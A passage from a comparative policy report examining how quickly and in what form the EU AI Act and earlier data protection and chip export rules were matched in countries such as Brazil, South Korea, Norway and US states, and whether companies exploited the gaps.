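| Law passed | August 2018 | November 2019 | August 2023 |
| Text | Close to the GDPR, with ten legal grounds for using data instead of six | Very close in its principles and individual rights | Much shorter, with no special category for sensitive data and no right to move data to another service |
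| Decisions made only by a computer | Right to a review, but not necessarily by a human | Right to ask for reconsideration or a new decision that is not purely automated | No specific right |
| Highest fine | 2% of revenue in Brazil, up to 50 million reais per breach | 5 million shillings or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower | 2.5 billion rupees |

The rules on automated decisions bear directly on AI. Under the GDPR, someone who is refused a loan by a purely automated decision can generally demand that a human review the case. Brazil's original law also included human review, but the government removed it before the law took effect, and in 2019 President Bolsonaro vetoed an attempt by Congress to restore it. Brazilian applicants can ask for a review, but the company may automate that review too.

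The GDPR allows a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Kenya changed "higher" to "lower" when it set its own two limits, so even the largest company faces a fine of at most 5 million shillings, which is well under 50,000 euros. However, Kenya requires many organisations to register with the regulator, which the GDPR does not generally require.

The three countries also differ over the regulator's independence. The GDPR requires "complete independence" and terms of at least four years. Kenya's president, with parliament's approval, appoints the data commissioner for a single six-year term. The single term is good protection on paper, since a commissioner who cannot be reappointed has less reason to please the government.

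In 2018, Brazil's president vetoed the clauses that created a regulator, saying Congress had no power to create one. The government then set one up inside the presidency, and it gained separate legal status only in 2022. India's law describes its Data Protection Board as independent, but the central government appoints the members for two-year terms, which it can renew. The government can also exempt state bodies from the law, which limits the Board's ability to protect citizens from the state.

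A jurisdiction can keep influencing a country that has already adopted its rules. Before the European Commission lets personal data flow freely to a foreign country, it must consider whether that country has an effective independent regulator. South Korea had a comprehensive data protection law from 2011, but ministries held many of the enforcement powers. Talks with the EU made little progress until Korea transferred those powers to an independent commission in 2020. The EU approved free data flows in December 2021. Access to data gave Korea a commercial reason to strengthen its regulator as well as to copy more of the EU's text.

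### When the window closes

A window closes formally on the compliance date in the receiving jurisdiction. It closes effectively when someone with the power to enforce the rule begins to do so. The source may be slow to enforce its own law too, so a fair comparison subtracts its date as well:

**Effective window = start of enforcement in the receiving jurisdiction − start of enforcement in the source**

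The GDPR began to apply on 25 May 2018, and Brazil's data protection law took effect on 18 September 2020, a formal gap of almost 28 months. Brazil's regulator had no directors until that November and could not impose penalties until August 2021. France's regulator fined Google 50 million euros in January 2019. Brazil's regulator announced its first fine, 14,400 reais against a small telecommunications company, in July 2023. Measured between those two fines, the enforcement gap was about four and a half years, and it is slightly longer if measured from earlier, smaller fines elsewhere in the EU.

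Kenya's law took effect 18 months after the GDPR, but its first commissioner did not take office until a year after that. The first penalty notice, against phone maker Oppo's Kenyan business, followed in December 2022. On the same measure, the effective window was just under four years. Kenya's law took effect ten months before Brazil's, and its first penalty came about half a year earlier.

The date of a first fine only roughly marks when a rule begins to affect companies. Companies may comply earlier because they expect enforcement, and regulators can change their behaviour through warnings that never lead to a penalty. One small fine also gives little idea of how a regulator would treat a global platform. A range is safer, running from when the authority has both staff and powers to its first penalty. For Brazil, that range is August 2021 to July 2023.

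Private lawsuits can close part of the gap sooner. Within two weeks of the Brazilian law taking effect, a judge in São Paulo used it to award damages against Cyrela, a property developer that had shared a customer's data. A higher court later reversed the ruling, but the case shows that courts can apply a law before its regulator starts enforcing it. How much lawsuits help depends on whether people can afford to sue and can discover a breach, which is often hard when an AI system made the decision.

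India may be an example of a long formal delay. It adopted its detailed data protection rules in November 2025 and gave companies eighteen months before most duties begin. On that timetable, those duties will start nine years after the GDPR's and nearly four years after India's parliament passed the law.

### Whether EEA law is a transplant

When the Joint Committee incorporates an EU act, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein adopt its text almost word for word. This is a transplant by Watson's definition, since a rule moves from one legal system to another. The conditions for it are unusually good because experts from the three states help prepare many of the laws, and their lawyers have worked with EU law for three decades. Berkowitz and colleagues' term for such countries is "receptive".

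Kahn-Freund would probably place such acts in a separate group. He distinguished using foreign law to unify rules internationally from using it to reform a country's own society, and thought unification usually met fewer obstacles. His examples included Britain's adjustment to European Community law after it joined in 1973. But Britain had accepted the Community's institutions along with its rules. The three EEA EFTA states accept the rules but keep separate institutions, so they face the kind of political obstacle he considered hardest to overcome.

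The EEA also has an answer to Legrand, because its arrangements are meant to keep the meaning of rules the same on both sides, as well as the words. Ordinarily, a country that copies a law can interpret it as it likes, and nobody in the source country can object. In the EEA, courts must follow relevant rulings that the EU's Court of Justice gave before the parties signed the agreement in 1992, and the EFTA Court must take due account of later ones. The EFTA Surveillance Authority can take a government to court for misapplying a rule.

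A country that adopts a rule into its own law does not always apply it correctly. From June 2012, Norway was bound by an EU regulation that protects people's right to certain social security benefits when they stay in another EEA country, and it had made the text part of its own law. Its welfare agency nevertheless kept requiring people on sickness benefits to stay in Norway unless they had permission to leave. The agency reclaimed money from people who had travelled and reported some of them to the police. Courts convicted dozens of them of fraud, and many went to prison.

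A government-appointed inquiry later found that officials, prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges had all overlooked the European rules. The government made the error public in October 2019, more than seven years after the regulation became binding in Norway.

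## How fast and in what form AI laws have spread outside the European Economic Area

Unlike Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, most countries have no treaty duty to follow the EU's AI rules, including South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Canada and Brazil. If one of them lacks a rule that the EU has, its legislators may be slow to adopt it or may not want it. If they don't want it, W cannot be calculated, because the country will never have a compliance date.

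### How researchers measure the spread of laws

Charles Shipan and Craig Volden, in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), distinguished four reasons why one government's policy might affect another's:

- Learning: officials see that a policy worked elsewhere.
- Economic competition: they want to attract business, or fear losing it to a neighbour.
- Imitation: they copy a government they want to resemble, whether or not its policy worked.
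- Coercion: a more powerful government pushes them.

They tested these on the spread of smoking restrictions among 675 large American cities between 1975 and 2000 and found evidence for all four. The effect of imitation faded quickly. Coercion could also stop a policy from spreading, since cities were less likely to act when state law barred them from adopting stricter rules than the state's. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) applies a similar list to AI policy but replaces imitation with norms shared by professional networks.

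Research on how policies spread goes back to Jack Walker, who in 1969 compared how early each US state had adopted 88 programmes. Larger and richer states tended to adopt first, and the time a programme took to spread had roughly halved since the late nineteenth century. But Walker gave each state a single score, so his method could not explain why a state acted when it did.

Researchers now usually answer that with event-history analysis, which follows every government year by year until it adopts the policy or the study ends. A common version is

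**h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(βx)**

The hazard, h(t), is roughly the chance that a government without the policy will adopt it in year t. The baseline, h₀(t), is that chance when the factor under study, x, equals zero. If x is the number of neighbours that already have the policy, β measures the effect of each additional one, which multiplies the hazard by exp(β).

Suppose the baseline is 4 percent a year and β is 0.5. A state with two adopting neighbours has a hazard 2.7 times the baseline, or about 11 percent a year. If both rates hold for ten years, about 67 percent of the states with no adopting neighbours will still lack the policy, compared with 34 percent of the states with two.

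Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry used a model closely related to this one in their 1990 study of state lotteries. They found that a state was more likely to start a lottery when more of its neighbours had one, when its finances were weak, and in election years. The neighbour effect became a classic result, but it does not by itself explain why neighbours mattered. Legislators may have learned from neighbouring states, or they may have wanted to stop residents from crossing the border to buy tickets.

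The basic model also has trouble with governments that will never adopt a policy. Medical researchers face the same problem when a treatment cures some patients, who will then never relapse. They divide the survival curve into two groups:

**S(t) = π + (1 − π) · S₁(t)**

Here π is the share of countries that will never adopt the law, and S₁(t) is the share of eventual adopters that have not yet adopted it by time t. If 60 percent of countries never adopt it, the curve falls and then levels off at 60 percent. In the first few years, it can look the same as the curve for a group in which every country eventually adopts, but slowly. The EU adopted the AI Act only two and a half years ago, so we cannot yet tell slow countries from unwilling ones by counting adoptions. For now, we have to read their laws and plans.

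General AI laws are also too few for a reliable estimate of β. Quantitative work in 2026 has looked at softer instruments, which are more numerous. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) compares the content and citations of American states' guidance on AI in schools. A citation is better evidence of influence than a resemblance, because it shows that officials knew of a particular document. The study of AI registers, in which governments list the AI systems they use, gives a reason for caution about resemblance. Two registers may look alike because one government copied the other, or because both faced the same administrative problem or had the same few words for describing AI.

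### South Korea

South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, six months after the EU adopted the AI Act. The Korean law took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026) ranks the country directly behind the EU. *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Eichen) describes the law as following the EU's and Colorado's in moving towards risk-based regulation.

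South Korea requires operators of "high-impact" AI to manage risks, provide human oversight, be able to explain the system and keep records, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The EU imposes similar duties on high-risk systems. Korean providers must also tell users in advance when they use generative or high-impact AI, and must label realistic synthetic images, video and audio. Developers of the largest models have further safety duties, and foreign companies above certain sizes must appoint a representative in Korea.

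But the Korean law has no list of banned practices. Its rules for the largest models apply only if a model was trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and meets other criteria. That computing threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about 20,000 dollars), a tiny fraction of the AI Act's maximum.

The dates also suggest that Korea was not simply following the EU. Its duties for high-impact AI began more than 22 months before the EU's high-risk duties are due to start, and its transparency duties began six months before the EU's. The EU was first only with its rules for general-purpose models, by a little under six months. If Korea is treated as the receiving jurisdiction, its window for high-risk AI is about minus 22 months, because people in the EU are still waiting for the high-risk duties to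 start.

That lead is smaller in practice than on paper. The Korean science ministry refused to suspend the law's duties (Yoo 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*), but it is deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. An analysis from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the grace period as lasting several years and quotes ministry documents as seeking an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". On either account, a company that ignored the law in 2026 ran little risk of a fine.

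Ten months after South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect, it was also unclear whom the law binds. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports an example from Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the Korean firm Bae, Kim & Lee. A bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applications, and uses it only internally, could argue that it provides loans rather than AI and so owes applicants no notice. Kang did not claim that this reading was correct, and wanted the government to rule it out. The EU's AI Act leaves less room for the argument because it also binds organisations that use AI in their own work.

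Kang also found it unclear whether high-impact AI includes insurance pricing, automated investing or personnel decisions other than hiring. So a call centre in Seoul that scored its workers' moods could not be sure whether the duties for high-impact AI applied to it, whereas the EU bans the same software.

In its later changes to the law, Korea is developing its own system rather than moving towards the EU's, and promoting the industry matters at least as much in that system as restraining it. *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* (이, 2026) describes an October amendment that requires government-backed projects to share their AI training data through a public hub. In November the government decided to rely on the Basic Act and existing laws wherever possible, and to write separate laws only for gaps such as defence (서울신문, *AI 입법 중복 막는다…정부, 기본법 중심 정비*, 2026).

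### Brazil

Brazil's AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, is much closer to the AI Act. Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, analysed the text that went to the Senate floor. Their organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, had contributed to the original draft and supported the bill. The text bans some uses as excessively risky, imposes duties on high-risk uses and has provisions on general-purpose AI. The high-risk list includes hiring, education, essential services and medical diagnosis, much as in the EU.

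The Brazilian text also departs from the AI Act in both directions:

- It bans autonomous weapons, which the AI Act leaves out along with all purely military AI.
- It bans social scoring only by public authorities, whereas the EU's ban also covers companies.
- It treats biometric emotion recognition as high-risk. The EU bans it outright in workplaces and schools.
- It protects copyright holders whose work developers use, a politically prominent issue in Brazil.

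The text would let people affected by a high-risk system demand an explanation and a review by a human. For those systems, this would restore the human review that Brazil's government had removed from the data protection law. The text also banned AI that enables the production of child abuse material. The EU's own ban on such systems began to apply on 2 December 2026, almost exactly two years later. Even a country that closely follows EU rules may therefore come up with a rule before the EU does.

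During 2024 the senators dropped the idea of one central AI authority and chose to rely on existing regulators for fields such as telecommunications, aviation and banking. They also removed protections for workers after requests from the national industry confederation.

Brazil's Senate approved the AI bill on 10 December 2024, and it has been in the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, ever since. The law firm TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the Chamber's president and the deputy responsible for the bill agreed to schedule the committee report for 19 May 2026 and the vote for 27 May. They missed both dates. In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would have to wait until after the October elections. The special committee had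 still not delivered its report in early August, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026), and the bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November, according to Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026).

Other Brazilian authorities have filled part of the gap, as TozziniFreire explains. The data protection authority lets three companies test AI systems under its supervision. The telecommunications regulator requires operators that use AI to follow principles such as non-discrimination and transparency. Since 26 August 2026, the medical council has barred AI systems from giving patients a diagnosis directly, a ban the AI Act does not contain. These rules protect people in particular fields, but not job applicants rejected by software.

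### Japan, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada

Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, and it was fully in force by September. It sets up a government AI headquarters under the prime minister and requires a national AI plan. Companies must cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harmful uses and give advice. The law contains no bans, no high-risk category and no fines. Japan's government had studied the EU's approach and chose to rely mainly on guidance and existing law, so it left fines out deliberately and is not working to add them.

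The United Kingdom left the EU's single market at the end of 2020, less than four months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. In 2023 its government decided that existing regulators should apply five general principles to AI without a new statute. A new government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models, a much narrower scope than the AI Act's, but had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025.

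Britain kept the GDPR's restrictions on fully automated decisions when it left the EU, but Parliament relaxed them in 2025. The window formula cannot describe this change, because both sides had the rule at first and Britain later weakened it.

Swiss officials gave the government three options: continue with rules for individual sectors, ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, or ratify it and also adopt something like the AI Act. In February 2025 the government chose to ratify the convention without adopting an equivalent of the AI Act. It plans to implement the convention mainly by changing existing laws, and asked for a draft by the end of 2026. The draft will then go through public consultation, both chambers of parliament and possibly a referendum, so any Swiss law is probably years away.

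For a while, Canada appeared to be following the EU closely. Its government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, fourteen months after the European Commission proposed its AI law and two years before the EU adopted it. The Canadian bill regulated "high-impact" systems but left the government to define them later. In late 2023 the responsible minister proposed bringing the bill closer to the EU's text, including by listing high-impact uses and adding duties for general-purpose systems.

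Canada's AI bill lapsed on 6 January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended. In June, the country's first AI minister said the new government would put less weight on regulation, and by the end of the year the government had introduced no replacement. An election and a change of priorities prevented the short gap between EU and Canadian rules that an observer might reasonably have forecast in 2023. A study of drafting times would not have predicted either change.

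### California and New York

The US states are a useful second test because they share a language, a federal constitution and most of the same AI companies. California enacted its law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the duties the two laws share start twelve months later in New York than in California.

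New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California enacted its law, and the original version was stricter in several ways. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, compares the versions in detail.

| | New York's original law | New York's amended law | California's law |
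|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Yearly independent audit | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Those that spend above set amounts on computing | Those with yearly revenue above $500 million | Same as New York's amended law |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent danger to life | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
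| Highest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

Much of the amended wording comes almost directly from California. Both laws define a frontier model by the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a catastrophic risk by the same figures of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than a billion dollars in damage. These matching numbers are stronger evidence of copying than a shared concern with risk would be. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, had already used the 10²⁶ threshold.

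New York lawmakers weakened their law overall by removing the audit requirement and the ban on unsafe releases to match California. The amended law lacks California's protection for employees who report dangers, and that difference will remain after 1 January 2027. New York also added its own requirement that large developers register with a new office in the state's financial regulator and help pay for it. The office can write further rules.

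### Colorado

Colorado adopted a broad law against discrimination by AI in May 2024, weeks before the EU adopted the AI Act. It was due to apply from 1 February 2026, but in 2025 legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that the state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026. The new law's compliance date is 1 January 2027. The original Act never applied to anyone, although Eichen named it as a forerunner of Korea's law, which has been in force since January 2026.

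PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes Colorado's new law as shifting attention from the technology to its results. An organisation must tell people when it uses AI to help decide matters such as loans, housing or jobs. If the decision goes against them, the organisation must explain what part the AI played and how they can correct inaccurate personal data.

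The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, wants even the new date pushed back. In October, the Chamber's Jordan Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months between the final version of Colorado's detailed rules and the first duties under them. According to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the attorney general's office has kept the January date and offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw has an obvious interest in delay, but is right that this promise does not bind the office. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, adds that enforcement is on hold because Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the earlier law in April.

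California's rules on automated decisions, which are separate from its frontier law, start on the same day as Colorado's but cover different conduct. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that California's rules apply only to businesses above certain sizes, and only if no human with real authority reviews the result. Colorado's law applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits, whenever the AI's output materially influences the decision.

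If a small housing charity used software to score applicants and a trained employee considered each score before deciding, the charity would have duties in Colorado but none in California. A large company that let software decide alone would have duties in both states, and California would generally also require it to offer an alternative to the automated decision or an appeal to a human. This difference in coverage is not due to timing, so waiting will not remove it.

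### Federal law in the United States

Congress had passed no general AI law by early December 2026, so the states still set most of the binding rules. *Regulating AI* (2026) recounts that the Trump administration proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, backed by a threat to withhold federal money, and that Congress rejected the moratorium. Cooley reports that in March 2026 the White House was again urging Congress to override state AI laws.

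Diffusion researchers would call this coercion against a policy, like the state laws that kept American cities from restricting smoking. If Congress passed such a law without imposing equivalent duties, it would close the gap between California and the other states by removing California's protection. A federal statute with strong duties would instead bring every state under one rule on the same day.

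### Late adopters or authors of different laws

| Jurisdiction | Law or bill | Compliance date | Penalties | Shared with the AI Act | Missing or different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Passed December 2024 | 22 January 2026 | Fines mostly deferred for at least a year | Risk categories, transparency, duties for the largest models | No bans, very low fines |
| Japan | Passed May 2025 | September 2025 | None | Concern with harmful uses | Almost all binding duties on companies |
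| United Kingdom | No general law by the end of 2025 | None | None | Some general principles | Bans, risk categories, duties for models |
| Switzerland | Draft due by the end of 2026 | None | None | Some principles, through the convention | A general system of risk categories |
| Canada | Bill introduced June 2022, lapsed January 2025 | None | None | Rules for high-impact systems, in the bill | Everything, since the bill lapsed |
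| Brazil | Senate approval December 2024 | None | None yet | Bans, high-risk list, general-purpose AI | No central authority, more on copyright |
| California (frontier law) | Enacted September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | No grace period | Safety plans and incident reports for the largest models | High-risk uses |
| New York | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | No grace period | Much the same as California | High-risk uses |
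| Colorado | Enacted May 2024, replaced May 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Informal promise of leniency | Concern with decisions on jobs, loans and housing | Bans, duties for general-purpose models |

Among the six countries, only Brazil looks like a late adopter of the EU's system. Its bill would cover much of the same conduct in much the same way, but still needs a vote. South Korea wrote a different law and began to apply parts of it before the EU. Japan and Switzerland considered the EU's approach and decided against it, and Britain's plans never went nearly as far. Canada began work on a similar law and then stopped. "Delay" mostly doesn't describe these five countries, because they have no scheduled legislation that would bring their rules into line with the EU's.

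New York is the clearest late adopter in the table, although it is adopting California's law. It had a text to copy, a governor who insisted on copying it and no foreign institution to accommodate. Even so, it copied only part of the text, and its window lasts a year.

The six countries are not a random sample, and a different choice might make the AI Act look more influential. For example, Vietnam and Kazakhstan both passed general AI laws in late 2025 that sort systems by risk. The classification also depends on how similar a country's rules must be to the EU's to count as the same. South Korea could fairly count as having the EU's rule for someone who cares mainly about whether companies must label synthetic images, but not for someone who cares about emotion recognition at work.

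A deliberate difference between jurisdictions may not last either. South Korea's data protection law moved closer to the EU's years after it was passed. A serious accident could lead the British or Japanese government to change its position faster than any treaty procedure would. The EU can also reduce a difference by weakening its own rules, as it did in the Omnibus. Calling a gap permanent is therefore a political forecast, and such forecasts can quickly prove wrong, as happened with Canada.

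For countries like these, it is more informative to first record which of the AI Act's rules each has matched, then compare dates only for those rules. By December 2026, South Korea had gone 22 months without equivalents to the EU's original bans. Because that gap has no scheduled end, this method does not count it as a window.

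## Whether companies use the gap

A delay in adopting AI rules affects people only if someone behaves differently during it. A company that voluntarily follows the AI Act in Norway gives Norwegians much of the Act's protection even without a Norwegian law. But if the company sells them a product that it could not sell in Sweden, where the Act applies, the lack of a Norwegian law matters a great deal.

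### How far the AI Act reaches

Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, writes that companies wishing to offer AI in Europe will have to follow the Act regardless of where they are established. Article 2 also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when someone in the EU uses their system's output. (A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work.)

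Suppose a recruitment firm in Bergen uses AI to score job applicants for an employer in Copenhagen. Once the EU AI Act's high-risk duties start, the firm will have to meet them for that work, even if its software never leaves Norway. It will have no such duties when it scores applicants for an employer in Trondheim. Article 2 of the Act protects people in the EU from foreign AI, so it will help Norwegians only if the firm chooses to treat both clients alike.

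It is sometimes unclear whether the EU's ban applies to a company outside the EU. If the Oslo call centre that scores its workers' moods sends the scores to a parent company in Stockholm, a regulator could argue that the ban applies because someone in the EU is using the output. The call centre could reply that the workers are all in Norway, and that the Act's preamble refers to output *intended* for use in the EU.

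### One version or two

The Bergen firm will probably use the same software for both clients, because maintaining two versions costs money. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this mechanism the "Brussels effect" in 2012. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applies it to the AI Act. A company decides whether to stay in the EU market under the new rules and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant version elsewhere too.

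Building on Bradford's work, they give five conditions that make a single version more likely:

- The EU market is large, both in itself and compared with the company's other markets, and a few multinational companies dominate the industry.
- The EU's rules are stricter than other countries' rules in at least some respects.
- The EU has the expertise to write workable rules and the capacity to punish companies that break them.
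- Customers keep buying when compliance raises the price or removes a feature.
- Maintaining two versions costs more than giving everyone the compliant one.

The last condition can be written as a simple comparison. A company that stays in the EU should sell one version if

**n × d < F**

where n is the number of customers outside the EU, d is the profit the company loses on each of them by giving them the compliant version, and F is the cost of maintaining a second version. Suppose a company has 200,000 customers in Norway and none elsewhere outside the EU, and would lose 2 euros a year on each. The total loss is 400,000 euros. If a second version costs a million euros a year, Norwegians get the EU version. If the company can switch a feature on or off by location for 50,000 euros, they probably don't.

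Large AI companies also sell in America and Asia, and many already maintain more than one version of their products. These companies only have to choose which existing version to offer in Norway. Norway's small size matters much less to that choice, because offering an existing version in one more country costs almost nothing.

Siegmann and Anderljung expected the effect to vary widely within the AI Act. They thought it likely for AI in medical devices and plausible for software that manages workers, since multinational companies sell both. They also thought it more likely for requirements that a developer has to build in early, such as risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity. Labelling synthetic images worldwide costs a company little, but so does removing the labels outside the EU.

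They expected the bans to have little effect outside the EU. A company can improve a high-risk system until it complies, but it often has to withdraw a banned one, which leaves no compliant version to sell abroad. They also thought that systems for government or mostly regional uses, such as policing, education and credit scoring, were unlikely to comply with EU rules elsewhere.

This forecast is unfavourable for Norway because the Brussels effect would be weakest for the original bans, which have the longest delay there of any part of the Act. The effect would be strongest for high-risk systems, whose EU duties have not begun. The forecast rests on the Commission's 2021 proposal and predates ChatGPT, so it is a limited guide to how providers of general-purpose models would respond to the final rules. Its distinction between improving a product and withdrawing it still seems sound.

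### Products that reached Norway late

Companies sometimes respond to European law by releasing a product later in Europe. They often treat Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein as part of the EU when they do so:

| Product | First release | Release in Norway | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threads, Meta's social network | 5 July 2023 | 14 December 2023 | 162 days |
| Advanced Voice Mode in ChatGPT, for paying users | 24 September 2024 | 22 October 2024 | 28 days |
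| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | 9 December 2024 | 28 February 2025 | 81 days |

OpenAI named Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein alongside the EU when it held back the voice mode. It also held back Sora from the whole EEA, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

These delays show how companies group countries, but they are weak evidence that companies will follow the AI Act where it does not apply. Both OpenAI products came out before any part of the Act applied in the EU. The GDPR already applied in the three EEA EFTA states, so OpenAI had a legal reason to treat them like EU members. Britain and Switzerland, which also had no equivalent of the AI Act, had to wait for Sora too.

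Threads is a better test, although it isn't an AI product. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram and Threads, said the European launch was delayed because it was difficult to comply with laws due to take effect the following year. Observers thought he mainly meant the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data across their services. That act did not apply in Norway, yet Norwegians waited as long as Swedes did. Privacy law may have played a part here too.

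In June 2024, Apple said it would not release its new AI features, Apple Intelligence, to users in the EU that year because of the Digital Markets Act. Its statement referred to the EU, not the EEA, which includes Norway. A company can therefore choose, without Norwegian law determining the choice, to treat Norway as part of Europe for one product but not for another.

A delayed launch makes a product safer for Norwegians only if the company uses the time to change it. Otherwise, they get the same product a few weeks or months later. The delays in the table are much shorter than the window for the AI Act's bans, which has already lasted 22 months.

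### Employers, schools and police

The Brussels effect works through companies that sell in the EU. An employer in Tromsø, a school in Reykjavik or a Norwegian police district sells nothing in the EU, so it does not risk losing that market by using a system the EU has banned.

Several of the bans concern what organisations do to people under their authority, namely emotion recognition at work and in schools, certain predictions that a person will commit a crime, and live facial recognition by police in public places. In Norway and Iceland, only older laws restrict the organisations that use such systems.

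These are examples of what the missing law leaves open, not reports of what Norwegian or Icelandic organisations have done. Such uses would be hard to detect. Employers do not have to announce what software they have bought, and no Norwegian authority is yet responsible for looking for breaches of the AI Act. A case would most likely become known through a complaint under privacy or labour law, but the complainant would first have to know that the software existed. Even a long period without a known case would therefore be weak evidence that nobody uses these systems.

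Supply limits these organisations to some extent, because some suppliers may stop making emotion recognition systems if the EU's bans shrink the market. But a supplier from outside the EU can still sell to a Norwegian school, and so can a small Norwegian company that builds a system only for Norwegian schools. Such a company doesn't have the cost of maintaining a separate EU version.

### Models that anyone can download

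An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computer. The developer then loses most of its control over where and how people use the model. It cannot switch off a feature in Germany and leave it on in Norway, or withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

If developers build in safeguards to comply with EU rules, Norwegians get them too, because everyone downloads the same file. But users can often remove the safeguards, and a model from a developer who ignores those rules is available in every country.

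Hugging Face, the largest public library of such models, also hosts "Spaces", small web apps that let visitors run a model without downloading it. The Next Web reports on an investigation by AI Forensics, a non-profit research group, into Spaces that people can use to make sexual images of others without their consent. Hugging Face's rules forbid these images, but only 3 percent of the audited Spaces moderated their output. The Next Web argues that laws against "nudifier" apps, which digitally undress people in photographs, miss this source because banning an app can leave the model behind it online.

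That criticism is only partly fair, because the EU's ban also applies to general systems that lack adequate safeguards and can make such images without significant technical modification. The EU acknowledges in the preamble that how a provider can reasonably correct a problem depends on how it distributes the system, and gives open-source releases as an example. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and block it, but it can do much less about a model file it has already published.

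A ban that applies to users matters more for open models, because the user may be the only person a regulator can reach. The EU's ban covers deployers who deliberately use an otherwise lawful system to make these images, and people who get around the safeguards.

### Chip equipment and the gap of 2022–2023

Sales of chipmaking equipment provide some of the best figures on how buyers behave when one country restricts a product before its allies do. Advanced AI models need advanced chips, and a handful of companies make the machines that produce those chips. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American, Tokyo Electron is Japanese and ASML is Dutch.

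On 7 October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. Japan and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to adopt similar controls on equipment. Japan's controls took effect on 23 July 2023, 289 days after the US restrictions, and the Dutch controls took effect on 1 September, after 329 days.

For some Dutch machines, the window lasted longer in practice. ASML said it had licences to keep shipping certain restricted models until the end of 2023, although the Dutch government withdrew part of that permission shortly before then. It was almost fifteen months long if measured to 1 January 2024.

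Some rules applied throughout the gap. The Netherlands had kept ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China since 2019. The American rules also barred US citizens and residents from helping China's most advanced chip factories without a licence, wherever their employer was based, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. The gap mainly left open trade in the next most advanced equipment.

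Chinese purchases then rose sharply. SEMI, the equipment makers' trade association, put Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment at 28.3 billion dollars in 2022, 36.6 billion in 2023 and 49.6 billion in 2024. Chinese customs recorded almost 5 billion dollars of imports of this equipment in June and July 2023, about 70 percent more than in the same months of 2022. Most came from Japan and the Netherlands, whose new controls were about to start or had just started.

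Some Chinese companies very probably used the gap to stockpile. They had plenty of warning, since the Dutch government announced its plans in March and the controls began in September.

ASML, however, said its Chinese sales came mostly from older orders for machines that make less advanced chips. In the previous two years it had delivered less than half of what Chinese customers had ordered, because demand from other countries was high. When the chip market weakened in 2023 and customers elsewhere postponed deliveries, Chinese buyers moved up the queue. China was also subsidising a large expansion in the production of ordinary chips, which the controls were not meant to stop.

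ASML had an interest in playing down the idea that its customers were racing to beat the controls. But we can test its account by comparing ASML with Lam Research, an American company. Lam had been under the US controls since October 2022, so its customers had no comparable gap to use.

| Quarter | China's share of ASML's system sales | China's share of Lam Research's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2023 | 8% | 22% |
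| April–June 2023 | 24% | 26% |
| July–September 2023 | 46% | 48% |
| October–December 2023 | 39% | 40% |
| January–March 2024 | 49% | 42% |

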